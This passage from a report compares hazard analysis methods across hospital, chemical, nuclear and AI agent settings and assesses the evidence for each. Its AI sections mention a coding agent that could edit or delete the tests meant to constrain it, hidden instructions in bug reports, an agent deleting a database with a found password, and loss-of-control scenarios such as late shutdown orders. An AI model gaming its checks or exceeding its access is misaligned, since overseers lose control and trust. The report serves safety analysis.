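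Another way to compare methods is to judge their procedures against a set of criteria. Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues did this for STPA and functional hazard analysis in *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* (2021). In functional hazard analysis, the analyst asks what would follow if each function of a system failed. They preferred STPA for systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy systems. This kind of comparison can show that a method has a step for a certain kind of hazard, but a team may still carry out that step badly.

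### Two hospital teams and one method

To find out how much an analysis depends on the people doing it, researchers can have different groups apply the same method. In two hospitals of the same British National Health Service trust, separate groups of staff from several professions carried out an FMEA of the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both groups divided the process into the same five steps: starting the drug, prescribing it, giving it, monitoring the patient, and stopping or continuing. Each group identified 50 ways the process could fail, but only 17 of these were common to both groups.

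The groups also scored the failures very differently for severity and detectability, and their risk priority numbers put the failures in different orders. A hospital that spent its safety budget on the top of one list would have neglected much of what the other group thought urgent. (In 2012, Shebl and colleagues checked a hospital FMEA against incident reports, which is a separate test from whether two teams agree.)

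Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the hospitals, since a failure that is likely in one may be nearly impossible in another that organizes its wards differently. The boundaries of a medication process are also less clearly defined than those of a braking system with a published diagram. Even so, the hospital groups, who used the same method, agreed on 34 per cent of each list, while Beer and Sulaman, who used different methods, agreed on about 60 per cent.

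This makes small differences between methods hard to trust. If two FMEA teams can each miss two thirds of the hazards the other finds, then eight or nine hazards not shared by an FMEA and an STPA may have little to do with the methods. In the Stuttgart experiment, too, no two groups used the same method on the same system, so nobody knows how much two STPA lists for the same train door would have differed. STPA's lead on all three systems is still some evidence of a real difference.

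### Seven teams and one ammonia store

After finding hazards, engineers often estimate how frequently each accident will happen and how far the harm will reach. Authorities use the results to decide how close to a plant people may live. Several groups of experts have tested whether these estimates are repeatable through benchmark exercises, in which every team analyzes the same plant.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an exercise in which seven European teams analyzed an ammonia store. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurized tanks, and pipelines and unloading points for ships and trucks. The teams, which included the British safety regulator and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, had the same documents and could visit the site and question the staff.

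To look for hazards, some teams worked back from an accident, some used HAZOP or a related method, and some went through the plant with checklists. The scenarios they chose differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events, which is a better result than the hospital groups achieved. However, the list of important events came from the exercise itself, so an event that all seven teams overlooked would not have counted against them.

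The teams agreed much less about numbers. Six of them estimated frequencies for the same set of accidents. One team expected a truck to break loose from its unloading arm about every 270 years, and another expected this about every 6.7 million years.

Some of the spread came from misunderstandings. For one pipeline, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres. Some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe was out of use, while others treated it as always running. The organizers therefore specified the lengths, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated their estimates. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this change.

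| Accident | First estimates | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck breaks loose from unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurized storage tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Sharing the assumptions brought the pipe estimates much closer together. It hardly helped with the storage tank, and for the truck's tank the estimates moved further apart, because one team's new figure was more than 600 times its old one.

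For the unloading arm, one team accounted for most of the remaining spread. It had divided the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves unintentionally, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team had to guess how likely the other three were. Its guesses were far larger than the published figure and therefore determined the total. If the team was right about those causes, the estimates based on published data were much too low.

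Estimates of the harm also varied. For a burst pressurized tank, the estimated distance at which the gas could still kill ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, so a town planner's decision would depend on which team did the analysis. The teams also interpreted a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed the whole tank vanished at once, some that the inner tank broke inside an intact concrete wall, and one that 40 per cent of the roof was lost.

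The teams' rankings of the accidents by likelihood were more consistent. Lauridsen and colleagues found good agreement on ranking among the six teams that calculated frequencies, all of which considered a burst truck tank the least likely accident or one of the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident, a method that ignores how good each safeguard is, and its ranking could not be reconciled with the others.

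A team working alone can't see this kind of disagreement, and its own margin of error is a poor guide to it. In an earlier European exercise on system reliability, according to Lauridsen and colleagues, individual teams gave error ranges that were significantly narrower than the spread of estimates between teams.

Common rules can reduce the spread in results. *Benchmark risk analysis models* describes a Dutch exercise in which five sets of tools gave results largely within a factor of ten of each other. Official Dutch handbooks prescribe frequencies and calculations for many accidents, and the results differed more where no established procedure existed. Teams that take a number from the same handbook will agree on it even if it is wrong.

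Nuclear engineers have run similar exercises on failures with a shared cause. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams studied a backup water supply at the Grohnde reactor in Germany. More recently, *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) compared six organizations' fault tree models of an invented plant with a digital reactor shutdown system. (PSA stands for probabilistic safety assessment.) All six organizations used the same plant description and the same invented failure rates.

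Porthin and colleagues report "extreme variability" in the first results, mainly because the organizations differed on which redundant parts could fail together. The organizations then agreed on how to define these groups of parts and corrected some mistakes that the comparison had exposed, such as reading a probability of failure per demand as a failure rate per hour. In the final models, the highest estimate for damage to the reactor core was only 24 per cent above the lowest.

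The estimate they agreed on depended on an assumption that none of them could check, because the plant was invented. The shutdown system had two nearly identical halves, and the models allowed one cause to disable both. When the organizations assumed that the halves were fully independent, the estimated probability of the shutdown signal failing dropped about a thousandfold in most of the models. All six organizations agreed closely under either assumption. Likewise, the invoicing company's developers could all agree on an estimate that is far too optimistic because it treats the writing and reviewing copies of its AI model as independent.

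### Estimating what both teams missed

None of these studies had a complete list of the real hazards, so none could measure coverage. But the overlap between two teams' lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards both teams missed. Biologists use the same reasoning, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a pond. They catch and mark 100 fish, put them back, and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, then about a fifth of all the fish are probably marked, which puts the total at about 500. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect the same program or document.

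Suppose a system has N hazards. One team finds n₁ of them, another finds n₂, and m are on both lists. If the teams search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the first team should find the same share of the second team's hazards as of all hazards:

m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N

Rearranging this gives

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

For the collision avoidance system, N ≈ 21 × 22/13, or about 36. Beer and Sulaman found 30 distinct hazards between them, so both missed an estimated five or six. Each found about 60 per cent of the estimated total, and together they found 84 per cent. For the hospital groups, N ≈ 50 × 50/17, or about 147. They found 83 distinct failures between them, so both missed an estimated 64. Each group found 34 per cent of the estimated total, and together they found 56 per cent.

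The estimates are sensitive to how people match the lists. Somebody has to decide whether "wrong dose" on one list is the same failure as "dose not adjusted for the patient's weight" on another. If the hospital groups had shared 20 failures, the estimated total would be 125, and with 14 shared failures it would be 179. Sulaman's first comparison had 12 matches, and Beer added one more when he checked it. Two of Sulaman's hazards were so broad that each matched two of Beer's, so the 13 shared entries on the FMEA list correspond to only 11 on the STPA list. Merging Beer's narrower entries would leave him with 19 hazards and change the estimate to 22 × 19/11 = 38, including eight hazards that neither of them found.

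Dependence between the analyses can distort the estimate more. For example, a system might have 100 hazards, 40 obvious and 60 obscure, and each team might have a 90 per cent chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10 per cent chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 42 hazards, and 33 of these are on both lists. The formula gives 42 × 42/33, or about 53. The teams have found 51 distinct hazards between them, so they would conclude that they had missed two or three, when they had missed 49.

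The error goes the other way if the teams are good at different things. Suppose the 100 hazards consist of 50 broken parts and 50 unsafe interactions. One method finds 80 per cent of the broken parts and 20 per cent of the interactions, and the other does the reverse. Each team finds 50 hazards, but only 16 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 156. Together the teams have found 84 hazards, so they would think they had missed 72 when they had missed 16.

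Beer and Sulaman used methods with different starting points, which would tend to make their estimate too high. But some hazards of a braking system are obvious to anyone, which would make it too low, and nobody can say which effect was larger. The hospital groups used the same method and had similar training, so their estimate of 147 is more likely to be too low, unless strict matching or real differences between the hospitals reduced the overlap. Comparing a STRIDE list with a MAESTRO list would raise the same difficulty as comparing FMEA with STPA. In every case, the formula leaves out hazards that neither team could have found and counts entries that are not real hazards.

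The invoicing company could still use it as a quick check. Two pairs of developers could each spend a day on a separate FMEA of the coding agent, then compare lists. Suppose one pair finds 24 hazards, the other finds 20, and only 8 are on both lists. The estimate is 24 × 20/8 = 60 hazards. The developers have found 36, which would leave about 24, so they should keep looking before they give the agent write access.

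If 18 hazards were on both lists, the estimate would be about 27, and the developers would already have listed 26. This large overlap should reassure them much less than the small overlap should worry them, because all four developers know the product from the inside, and perhaps none of them has thought of hidden instructions in bug reports.

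## Tests against accidents that had already happened

Nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards, but an accident reveals at least one that was real. In a retrospective test, the tester chooses a system that has had an accident, gives analysts its design documents without telling them what happened, and checks whether the hazards they list include the cause. Researchers could try a new method on twenty old accidents within weeks, but they might wait many years for twenty accidents in systems already analyzed with it.

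Hazards that often cause trouble appear often among the incidents, so a method that anticipates most of the incidents has found most of what goes wrong day to day. Rare disasters hardly appear, so a method can miss all of them and still score well.

### Twenty-two medication incidents

Shebl and colleagues compared the two hospital FMEAs of antibiotic use, which had only 17 failures in common, with the hospitals' incident reports. They searched the reports from January 2006 to January 2009, before the FMEA meetings, and found 52 about vancomycin or gentamicin. After they removed those outside the scope of the analyses, such as incidents involving children or dialysis patients, 22 were left.

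Thirteen of the 22, or 59 per cent, were of types that the FMEA teams had listed. Of the nine that the teams had missed, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Omitted doses were the most common incident in the database.

With only 22 incidents, the 59 per cent is a rough figure. If the incidents were independent, the true share could plausibly lie between about 39 and 77 per cent. They weren't really independent, because a single gap in the lists accounted for seven of the misses. If one team had added a row for omitted doses, the score would have been 20 out of 22, or 91 per cent.

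The teams worked in the hospitals where these incidents had occurred, so any hindsight should have raised their score. Perhaps missed doses were so routine that nobody thought of them as failures. HAZOP's guide word "no" would have prompted the teams to consider an omission at every step, and so would STPA's question about withholding a command. Shebl and colleagues conclude that FMEA teams probably need sources of information besides their own experience.

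The teams' scores did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The reports recorded no harm or minor harm, but most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7 out of 10. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the reporters described what had happened to the patient, while the teams imagined what could. Staff also don't report every incident, so the database is better evidence that doses go missing than of how often they do.

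### Why the risk priority number misleads

Shebl and colleagues also reject the formula that multiplies severity, probability and detectability. The three scales are ordinal, which means they only rank things. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose the invoicing company's team scores two failures. In one, the agent deletes the customer database, which gets 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 4 for detectability. In the other, the agent puts the wrong page numbers on invoices, which gets 3, 7 and 4. The products are

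10 × 2 × 4 = 80 and 3 × 7 × 4 = 84

so the page numbers come first. The team could just as well have labelled its ten grades of severity 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The order of the grades would be the same, but the deletion would now get 512 × 2 × 4 = 4,096 and the page numbers 4 × 7 × 4 = 112. A ranking that depends on such an arbitrary choice of labels is not a sound guide to what the team should fix first.

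Shebl and colleagues list further problems from an earlier critique by Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, and it is unclear what that gap means. Very different failures can also get the same number, because 60, 72 and 120 can each arise from 24 combinations of scores.

The same one-point change in a score can have very different effects on the product. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. One more point of severity raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216. Disagreements about scores, like those between the hospital teams, therefore matter even more.

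The silent failure of the company's test tool still deserves more attention than the crash, but it isn't necessarily ten times as risky just because its product is 189 and the crash's is 18.

### Blind trials in the nuclear industry

As nuclear plants replaced analog controls with digital ones, engineers had to find out which safety analysis methods worked for software. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the power industry, compared six methods on problems drawn from real cases and published the results in 2013. EPRI took events whose root causes were already known and asked people who knew nothing about the events to use the methods to find the same problems. Matt Gibson of EPRI described this procedure to safety advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Joint Digital Instrumentation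 and Control Materials Structures* (2023).

Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* lists one of these cases, a system that pumps water into a reactor at high pressure. A steam turbine drives the pump, and a controller adjusts the steam valve. According to slides on the NRC's website (2018), STPA identified the problem in a blind test. The unsafe command was to open the valve further during an accident when the turbine was already spinning too fast. In the scenario behind it, a signal enabled the controller too early.

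Despite this success, the study was less favorable to STPA overall. *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (Antonescu and Lai, 2015) records EPRI's conclusion that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several.

EPRI and the US government's Sandia National Laboratories then combined STPA with fault trees in a method called HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems). Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power*, explain that STPA is good at revealing new kinds of failure in digital parts, which fault trees have difficulty revealing. Analysts use the first three steps of STPA to list unsafe commands, then add them to an ordinary fault tree. The tree shows which commands could cause the loss alone and which could cause it only together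 with a hardware failure.

Williams and Clark tried this on a hypothetical system that supplies water to a plant's steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets and the combined tree had 256. Of the 220 new ones, 120 mixed unsafe commands with hardware failures and 100 contained only unsafe commands. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so engineers concerned with this loss could focus on the other ten.

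The developers report excellent results on real systems. *HAZCADS* (Clark and Williams, 2019) states, on a slide headed "Sales Pitch", that the method has "always uncovered the root cause", along with many more potential failure modes. Gibson put the success rate close to 100 per cent in trials where the analysts did not know about the event.

Neither statement gives the number of events, and a small number would leave the miss rate uncertain. If analysts had found the cause in every one of ten events, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, using the formula for failure-free trials. With five events, the upper bound would be 45 per cent.

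The "many more potential failure modes" could be valuable discoveries or false alarms. A method that listed every imaginable failure would always include the root cause, and even a random selection of 300 out of 400 possible scenarios would include it 75 per cent of the time. HAZCADS does not pick at random, but readers need to know how long its lists were, and how many of the listed failures could really happen, to judge its success rate.

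Long analyses also take time away from other safety work. Charles Brown, who chaired the meeting with Gibson, complained that anyone who worked through EPRI's guides would spend about three years and 5 million dollars before they had any hardware. He admitted he was being a little facetious.

### Accidents that earlier analysts had failed to prevent

The NRC also sponsored its own evaluation of STPA, in which 59 of its staff attended seminars and workshops (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*). In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people analyzed two real systems from nuclear plants. They learned about the actual design problems only after handing in their results. All the groups found real flaws that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent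 results.

The participants were blinded, but John Thomas, who wrote the report, co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. The groups could ask an expert facilitator questions about the process. A facilitator who knows the answer can unintentionally give it away, for example by showing more interest in one question than another. The seminars also opened with case studies of the kinds of problem STPA is meant to address, so participants could guess what sort of flaw to look for.

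Such hints are examples of hindsight leakage, in which knowledge of the accident reaches analysts who should be working without it. Leakage can also occur before the analysis starts, because a tester who selects the documents after an accident will tend to include the drawing that turned out to matter. Hindsight can affect the marking too, since a judge who knows the cause may accept a vague entry such as "controller receives bad data" as a correct answer.

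A more serious problem is that Thomas and colleagues used systems with flaws that professional teams had missed when they applied standard techniques. The standard techniques therefore score zero on these cases by definition.

Suppose an FMEA team has a 60 per cent chance of noticing any given flaw. The flaws that later cause accidents are among those the team missed. If a second FMEA team analyzed the same systems, it would find about 60 per cent of those flaws, while the first team had found none, even though both used the same method. This scenario is plausible, given how little the two hospital teams' lists overlapped.

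The NRC exercises therefore show that newly trained staff can find real flaws with STPA, but not that they would have found fewer with FMEA. To test that, some groups would have had to use a different method with the same documents, time and help. Thomas and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms the groups raised.

The trials of HAZCADS have the same weakness, as Gibson's own explanation of the results suggests. He told the advisers that HAZCADS was an improvement on engineers who had not looked for hazards systematically, rather than a perfect process. One organization had put its best people in a room for three weeks, and they still missed the problems. When he asked what method they had used, the answer was brainstorming. If he is right, another structured method might have produced much of the same improvement.

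The NRC participants thought STPA would complement the agency's existing reviews, but they were cautious about relying on it. In a section they wrote themselves, they noted that they didn't know how much the results depend on the analysts' competence and had no criteria for judging a finished analysis. They were particularly concerned about applicants who have no backup of a different design and whose case for safety depends on STPA having found every significant hazard.

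In *Hazard Analysis*, a report for the NRC, Rebstock (2022) found plenty of guidance on carrying out hazard analyses but little on reviewing them. He wrote that STPA and related methods were becoming dominant for complex digital systems, and that nothing guarantees they produce a complete set of questions.

### Using an existing risk model instead of an accident

A test can also use an older analysis as the list of correct answers. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment of the Loviisa Nuclear Power* (Koivisto, 2025) applied STPA to a backup cooling system at the Loviisa plant in Finland. The system pumps water into the spent fuel pool if normal cooling fails. Koivisto compared the results with the plant's existing risk model, which included four operator errors and 40 ways the system's 27 components could fail.

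STPA found all 40 component failures, as well as scenarios similar to all four operator errors. It also described the human errors in more detail than the existing model, which used one probability to cover every way operators might fail to recognize that they needed the system or fail to operate it. In one STPA scenario, an operator connects the pump to an emergency tank that is already empty, perhaps because of incorrect instructions.

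Koivisto nevertheless concluded that the benefits were "not enough to justify its use" in the plant's risk assessment. FMEA was probably more efficient at finding failures of single components, and STPA produced many scenarios without ranking them. The cooling system was also a poor test of STPA's strengths, because it has no automated control and people operate its valves by hand. Koivisto thought STPA might become more useful as plants rely more on software.

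The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Koivisto describes no blinding and notes that an analyst can write STPA scenarios to bring out single-component failures. Someone who had seen the FMEA could do this for each of its 40 entries. Sulaman finished his STPA of the car's braking system before Beer did the FMEA, and it did not match all of the FMEA's entries. Koivisto's comparison also can't reveal hazards missing from the existing model. But Koivisto found STPA too costly for the purpose, so the favorable findings are unlikely to come from an advocate of the method.

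### A fair test on AI agent incidents

Research on human error in nuclear plants offers a better model for such tests. The NRC describes an international study of methods for predicting how well operators will cope with an accident. Teams made predictions with different methods, and real crews then worked through the accidents in a simulator at Halden, Norway. An independent group compared the predictions with the data that the simulator's staff had collected on the crews. In a later American study sponsored by the NRC, several teams used each method, so the researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts.

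For AI agents, people with no stake in any of the methods should choose the incidents, using a rule fixed in advance. They might take every incident within a six-month period, provided they can get the design documents. They should also include some agents with no known incident, so that analysts can't assume there is a serious flaw to find. The documents and the version of the method should both date from before the incident, because a threat list that gained an entry afterwards will naturally cover that incident.

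It will be hard to find human analysts who have not read about the agent incidents of 2026. Testers can ask people which incidents they recognize and exclude those who know the case, though some will remember more than they realize. AI analysts are cheap enough that testers can repeat each analysis many times, but a model's training data may include the published accounts. The testers would need a model whose training data ends before the first account appeared, and would have to cut off its internet access. Changing the names in the documents would help only a little, because the model could still recognize an incident from its technical details.

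A better check is to also give analysts an altered copy of the design in which the real cause of the accident is impossible. Suppose an agent deleted a database using a password it found in a settings file. In the altered copy, that password only lets the agent read the database. An analyst who still reports that the agent could delete the database with this password is either remembering the incident or misreading the design, and the finding is a false alarm in both cases.

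The judges should not know which method produced each list, and they should decide beforehand what counts as finding the cause. "The agent may take harmful actions" is too vague to count, because an engineer couldn't change the design in response to it. Experts should check a random sample of the other entries to estimate the share of false alarms. One set of teams should spend the same time analyzing the system without any method, to show how much a method adds to careful thought.

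Such a test also needs more incidents than one might expect. Suppose one method finds the cause of 16 incidents out of 20 and another finds the cause of 12. The first finds six causes that the second misses, and the second finds two that the first misses. If the methods were equally good, the chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two would be about 29 per cent. With 60 incidents and the same proportions, the chance would be about 2 per cent.

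The invoicing company could run a much smaller test in about a week. If its developers kept the harmful changes they rejected, one of them could collect these as the known incidents. Colleagues from another product who have never seen the changes could then analyze the agent, some with FMEA and others with STPA. Comparing their analyses with the rejected changes would show which method is better for predicting mistakes in the agent's code, but not which is better for predicting what the agent might do once it can merge changes itself.

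## Old and new methods applied to AI agents

Until somebody runs a fair test of the methods on agent incidents, people choosing one have to rely on an argument about which methods suit agents and on a few early applications, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The argument supports the newer methods, but the evidence from the applications is more mixed.

### The mismatch argument

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that traditional hazard analysis has worked best when engineers could trace an accident to a broken part, in a system that mostly behaves the same way each time, doesn't learn, and pursues programmed objectives. AI systems may violate many of these conditions. An AI can also give commands while under someone's control, and risks can arise "even when every component is behaving exactly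 as intended". They conclude that many traditional methods may fail to identify such risks and that STPA is better suited to these risks.

This argument holds only if the older methods assume that parts are stable, that trouble starts with a failure, and that analysts know the design in advance. Agents must also break those assumptions, and analysts who use the older methods must miss hazards as a result.

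FMEA does start from parts and their failures, but fault trees are more flexible than the argument suggests. NASA's handbook allows a tree to contain hardware failures, human errors, software errors "or any other pertinent events", so the invoicing company could include "agent deletes a failing test" in its tree. HAZOP looks for deviations, which can occur while every component works. Still, a method can allow for an event without leading anyone to think of it. A fault tree analyst asks what could directly cause the event above, and someone who has never watched a coding agent may not think of a deleted test.

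The newer methods also need a known design. STPA begins with a diagram of who controls what, and MAESTRO begins with a list of components to sort into layers. If an agent starts other agents while it works, or installs a tool that nobody planned for, the diagram and the list go out of date, just as an FMEA table does.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of harm that occurs even though every tool works and there is no attacker. A calendar agent has tools to list events, change an event and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent reschedules the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues.

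An analyst could have anticipated this by going through the ways one tool's output can reach another, since there are only three tools. Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. A coding agent that can run any command is much closer to the kind of system at issue in the mismatch argument. It also blurs roles in the way Barrett and colleagues have in mind, because the tests at the invoicing company are supposed to constrain the agent, but an agent with write access can edit them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that an agent's decisions compound, so a small early mistake can affect everything that follows.

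But many of the faults in agents are ordinary software faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 385 faults from 40 public software projects for building or running agents. In 28.0 per cent of them, the root cause was a mismatch in data formats, in which one component passes on data in a form that another doesn't accept. In another 21.9 per cent, outside software had changed and the agent's code was no longer compatible with it. An FMEA team could have included both kinds of fault in its table.

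The way Shah and colleagues collected the faults makes component failures look more common than they are. They took closed bug reports and merged fixes, so every case was a defect that a developer had recognized and could fix. Such a collection might have missed the leaked appointment. Also, 234 of the faults came from frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, and only 37 from finished applications. The study is still evidence that component failures occur in agents.

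Some teams already use parts of FMEA on agents. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company Reins AI, adapted its severity categories to sort alerts from an agent system that checks accounting documents. In 220 runs on invented documents, their rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automatic tracking and 243 serious ones to a person. That would cut the reviewers' work 43-fold, but the team did not test whether those 243 were the right ones to review. The most consistent finding, present in every run, was a gap in how the system's stages fitted together. This is again an ordinary fault, though the team had picked an early system with known defects of this sort.

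Analysts can also find hazards that their method's assumptions leave out, as Beer did when his FMEA of the car's braking system found software errors. They can extend the method, too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an "AI-FMEA" that includes failures in an agent's planning and actions, and in communication between agents that work together. These entries come from knowledge of AI systems, so FMEA's track record is not evidence that the list is complete.

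The mismatch argument is therefore a good reason to suspect that the older methods, especially FMEA, miss some of an agent's hazards, but it can't show how many.

### Loss of control at a generic developer

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) acted on the mismatch argument. They asked how an AI company that uses its own coding agents internally could lose the ability to restrict, check, reverse or stop the agents' actions in time to prevent serious harm.

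Carlucci and colleagues first rejected quantitative risk modelling, which breaks a scenario into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities. The organization SaferAI has done this for cyberattacks that use AI, where modellers can take the steps from an established catalogue of attack techniques and base the numbers on decades of threat intelligence. Loss of control has no accepted list of steps, and no catastrophe has happened from which to calculate a rate. They also consider propensity evaluations, which test how inclined a model is to misbehave, too immature to supply the missing probabilities.

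Carlucci and colleagues object that fault trees trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They write that HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent and doesn't deal with adversaries. FMEA, they argue, lists the failures of single components and is less suited to risks that come from interactions. These objections concern the methods as people usually describe them. Carlucci and colleagues did not try the rejected methods on their scenario, so the study doesn't show what those methods would have missed.

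Carlucci and colleagues applied three other methods to a generic developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of these, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), is a relative of STPA that checks the plans for a system before it exists. They treated companies' published safety frameworks and existing regulations as the plans, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents describe incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict an agent, but don't specify who is responsible for either. They also don't specify who may narrow an agent's deployment, although they do specify who may widen it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may well have assigned these jobs internally.

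An FMEA team could easily overlook gaps like these, because a missing role won't be on its list of parts. The invoicing company could check for them in an afternoon. It may find that several people can extend the agent's permissions but nobody is responsible for reviewing those permissions.

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and found that the order to shut down an agent could come too late, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning is delayed. This is a real concern, but analysts could also have found it with older methods. The US military's FMEA procedure of 1980 already required them to check whether each part might fail to start on time.

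The third method Carlucci and colleagues used, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), looks for ways in which normal variation in everyday work can add up to harm. With it, they identified a risk that a company might relax several controls over a period of months, each time for a sensible reason, until little protection remains. FRAM assumes that technology varies little, so they had to override that assumption for the AI agent. It also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, and they had criticized HAZOP for much the same limitation.

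Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same sources "would plausibly produce different control structures and different hazard sets". That seems likely, given that the two hospital teams' FMEAs had only a third of their entries in common. Language models proposed many of the candidate scenarios, and nobody has checked the findings against a real company's operations. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both this paper and the one by Barrett and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence for STPA.

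The study compares the three methods with testing the AI model alone. It makes a good case that analysts should also look at the organization around the model, but a much weaker case that they need these methods to do it.

### STRIDE against a MAESTRO catalogue

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a study of online payments, tested an older method directly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an AI agent shop and pay on a user's behalf, using digitally signed authorizations called mandates. The signature protects a mandate once it exists, but not the product descriptions, messages and tool results the agent used to write it. The study used MAESTRO to look for threats in five kinds of AP2 deployment and catalogued 48.

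They then checked how many of the 48 threats STRIDE would find. They used STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model carries out the STRIDE analysis, and ran it once for each kind of deployment, which produced 124 entries in total. A second language model judged whether these entries covered each threat in the catalogue fully, partly or not at all.

| Family of threats | Fully covered | Partly covered | Missed | Total |
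|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate doesn't match what the user wanted | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| The wrong party appears to have authorized something | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| The system trusts illegitimate software or services | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| An approval becomes detached from its transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The records don't show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE covered 32 of the 48 threats at least partly, or 67 per cent. According to the mismatch argument, it should have had the most trouble with the first family, in which attackers typically mislead the agent, but it covered six of those ten. It did worst on missing records, covering three of seven, although the R in STRIDE stands for repudiation. OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, links untraceable agent actions to that category. The numbers are small, so the differences could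 be due to chance, but they aren't evidence that STRIDE fails mainly where agents are new.

STRIDE also added no new threats. Aviv and colleagues could match each of its 124 entries to at least one of the 48 threats in the MAESTRO catalogue. This is weak evidence that MAESTRO is the better method, because they used its catalogue as the list of correct answers. MAESTRO therefore scores 100 per cent by definition, and a threat that both methods overlooked counts against neither. The catalogue also set the standard for detail, since a STRIDE entry that left out a detail specific to AP2 got only partial credit. A broad entry, such as one about tampering with messages, will nearly always match something on a list of 48, even if it would have led a careful reader to a new threat.

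Such a comparison can be misleading, as the capture–recapture formula shows. The MAESTRO catalogue has 48 threats, and all 32 of STRIDE-GPT's threats are among them, so the estimated total is 48 × 32/32 = 48, which would mean that MAESTRO had found every threat. But the formula assumes independent searches, and Aviv and colleagues gave STRIDE-GPT the same account of the payment process and the same security definitions that they had used for the catalogue. They note that this may have increased the agreement.

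The two methods also had very different analysts. Researchers who had studied the protocol in depth built the catalogue, while STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model, applied STRIDE in five runs. More runs might have found more threats. But the language model had probably been trained on a good deal of text about attacks on agents, and an engineer with only the 1990s checklist might have found fewer threats than the program did.

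The AI judge is another source of doubt. Aviv and colleagues reviewed all 32 of its positive verdicts and changed one from full to partial, but they did not review the 16 misses in the same way. Two outside experts assessed whether each of those 16 was a genuine threat and distinct from the rest, but nobody checked whether the judge had overlooked a matching STRIDE entry. If it had overlooked matches for four of them, STRIDE's coverage would be 36 out of 48, or 75 per cent.

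Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had trouble with such judges. They built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, and compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of a scanner that searches the text for set patterns. The two agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.39 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The scanner may have been at fault, but they also report that one early result, a jump to full coverage, disappeared when they repeated the experiment under stricter settings. When the tool analyzed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 safety principles the researchers were looking for, while a weaker pair recovered 12, so a comparison of methods that relies on AI analysts also partly measures differences between models.

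The payment study is still the best evidence here on how well an older method works for agents. In that study, a checklist for ordinary software found about two thirds of the threats on a list made with a method designed for agents. The checklist is useful, but a team that relied on it alone could miss a threat that empties customers' accounts.

### Scoring the threats

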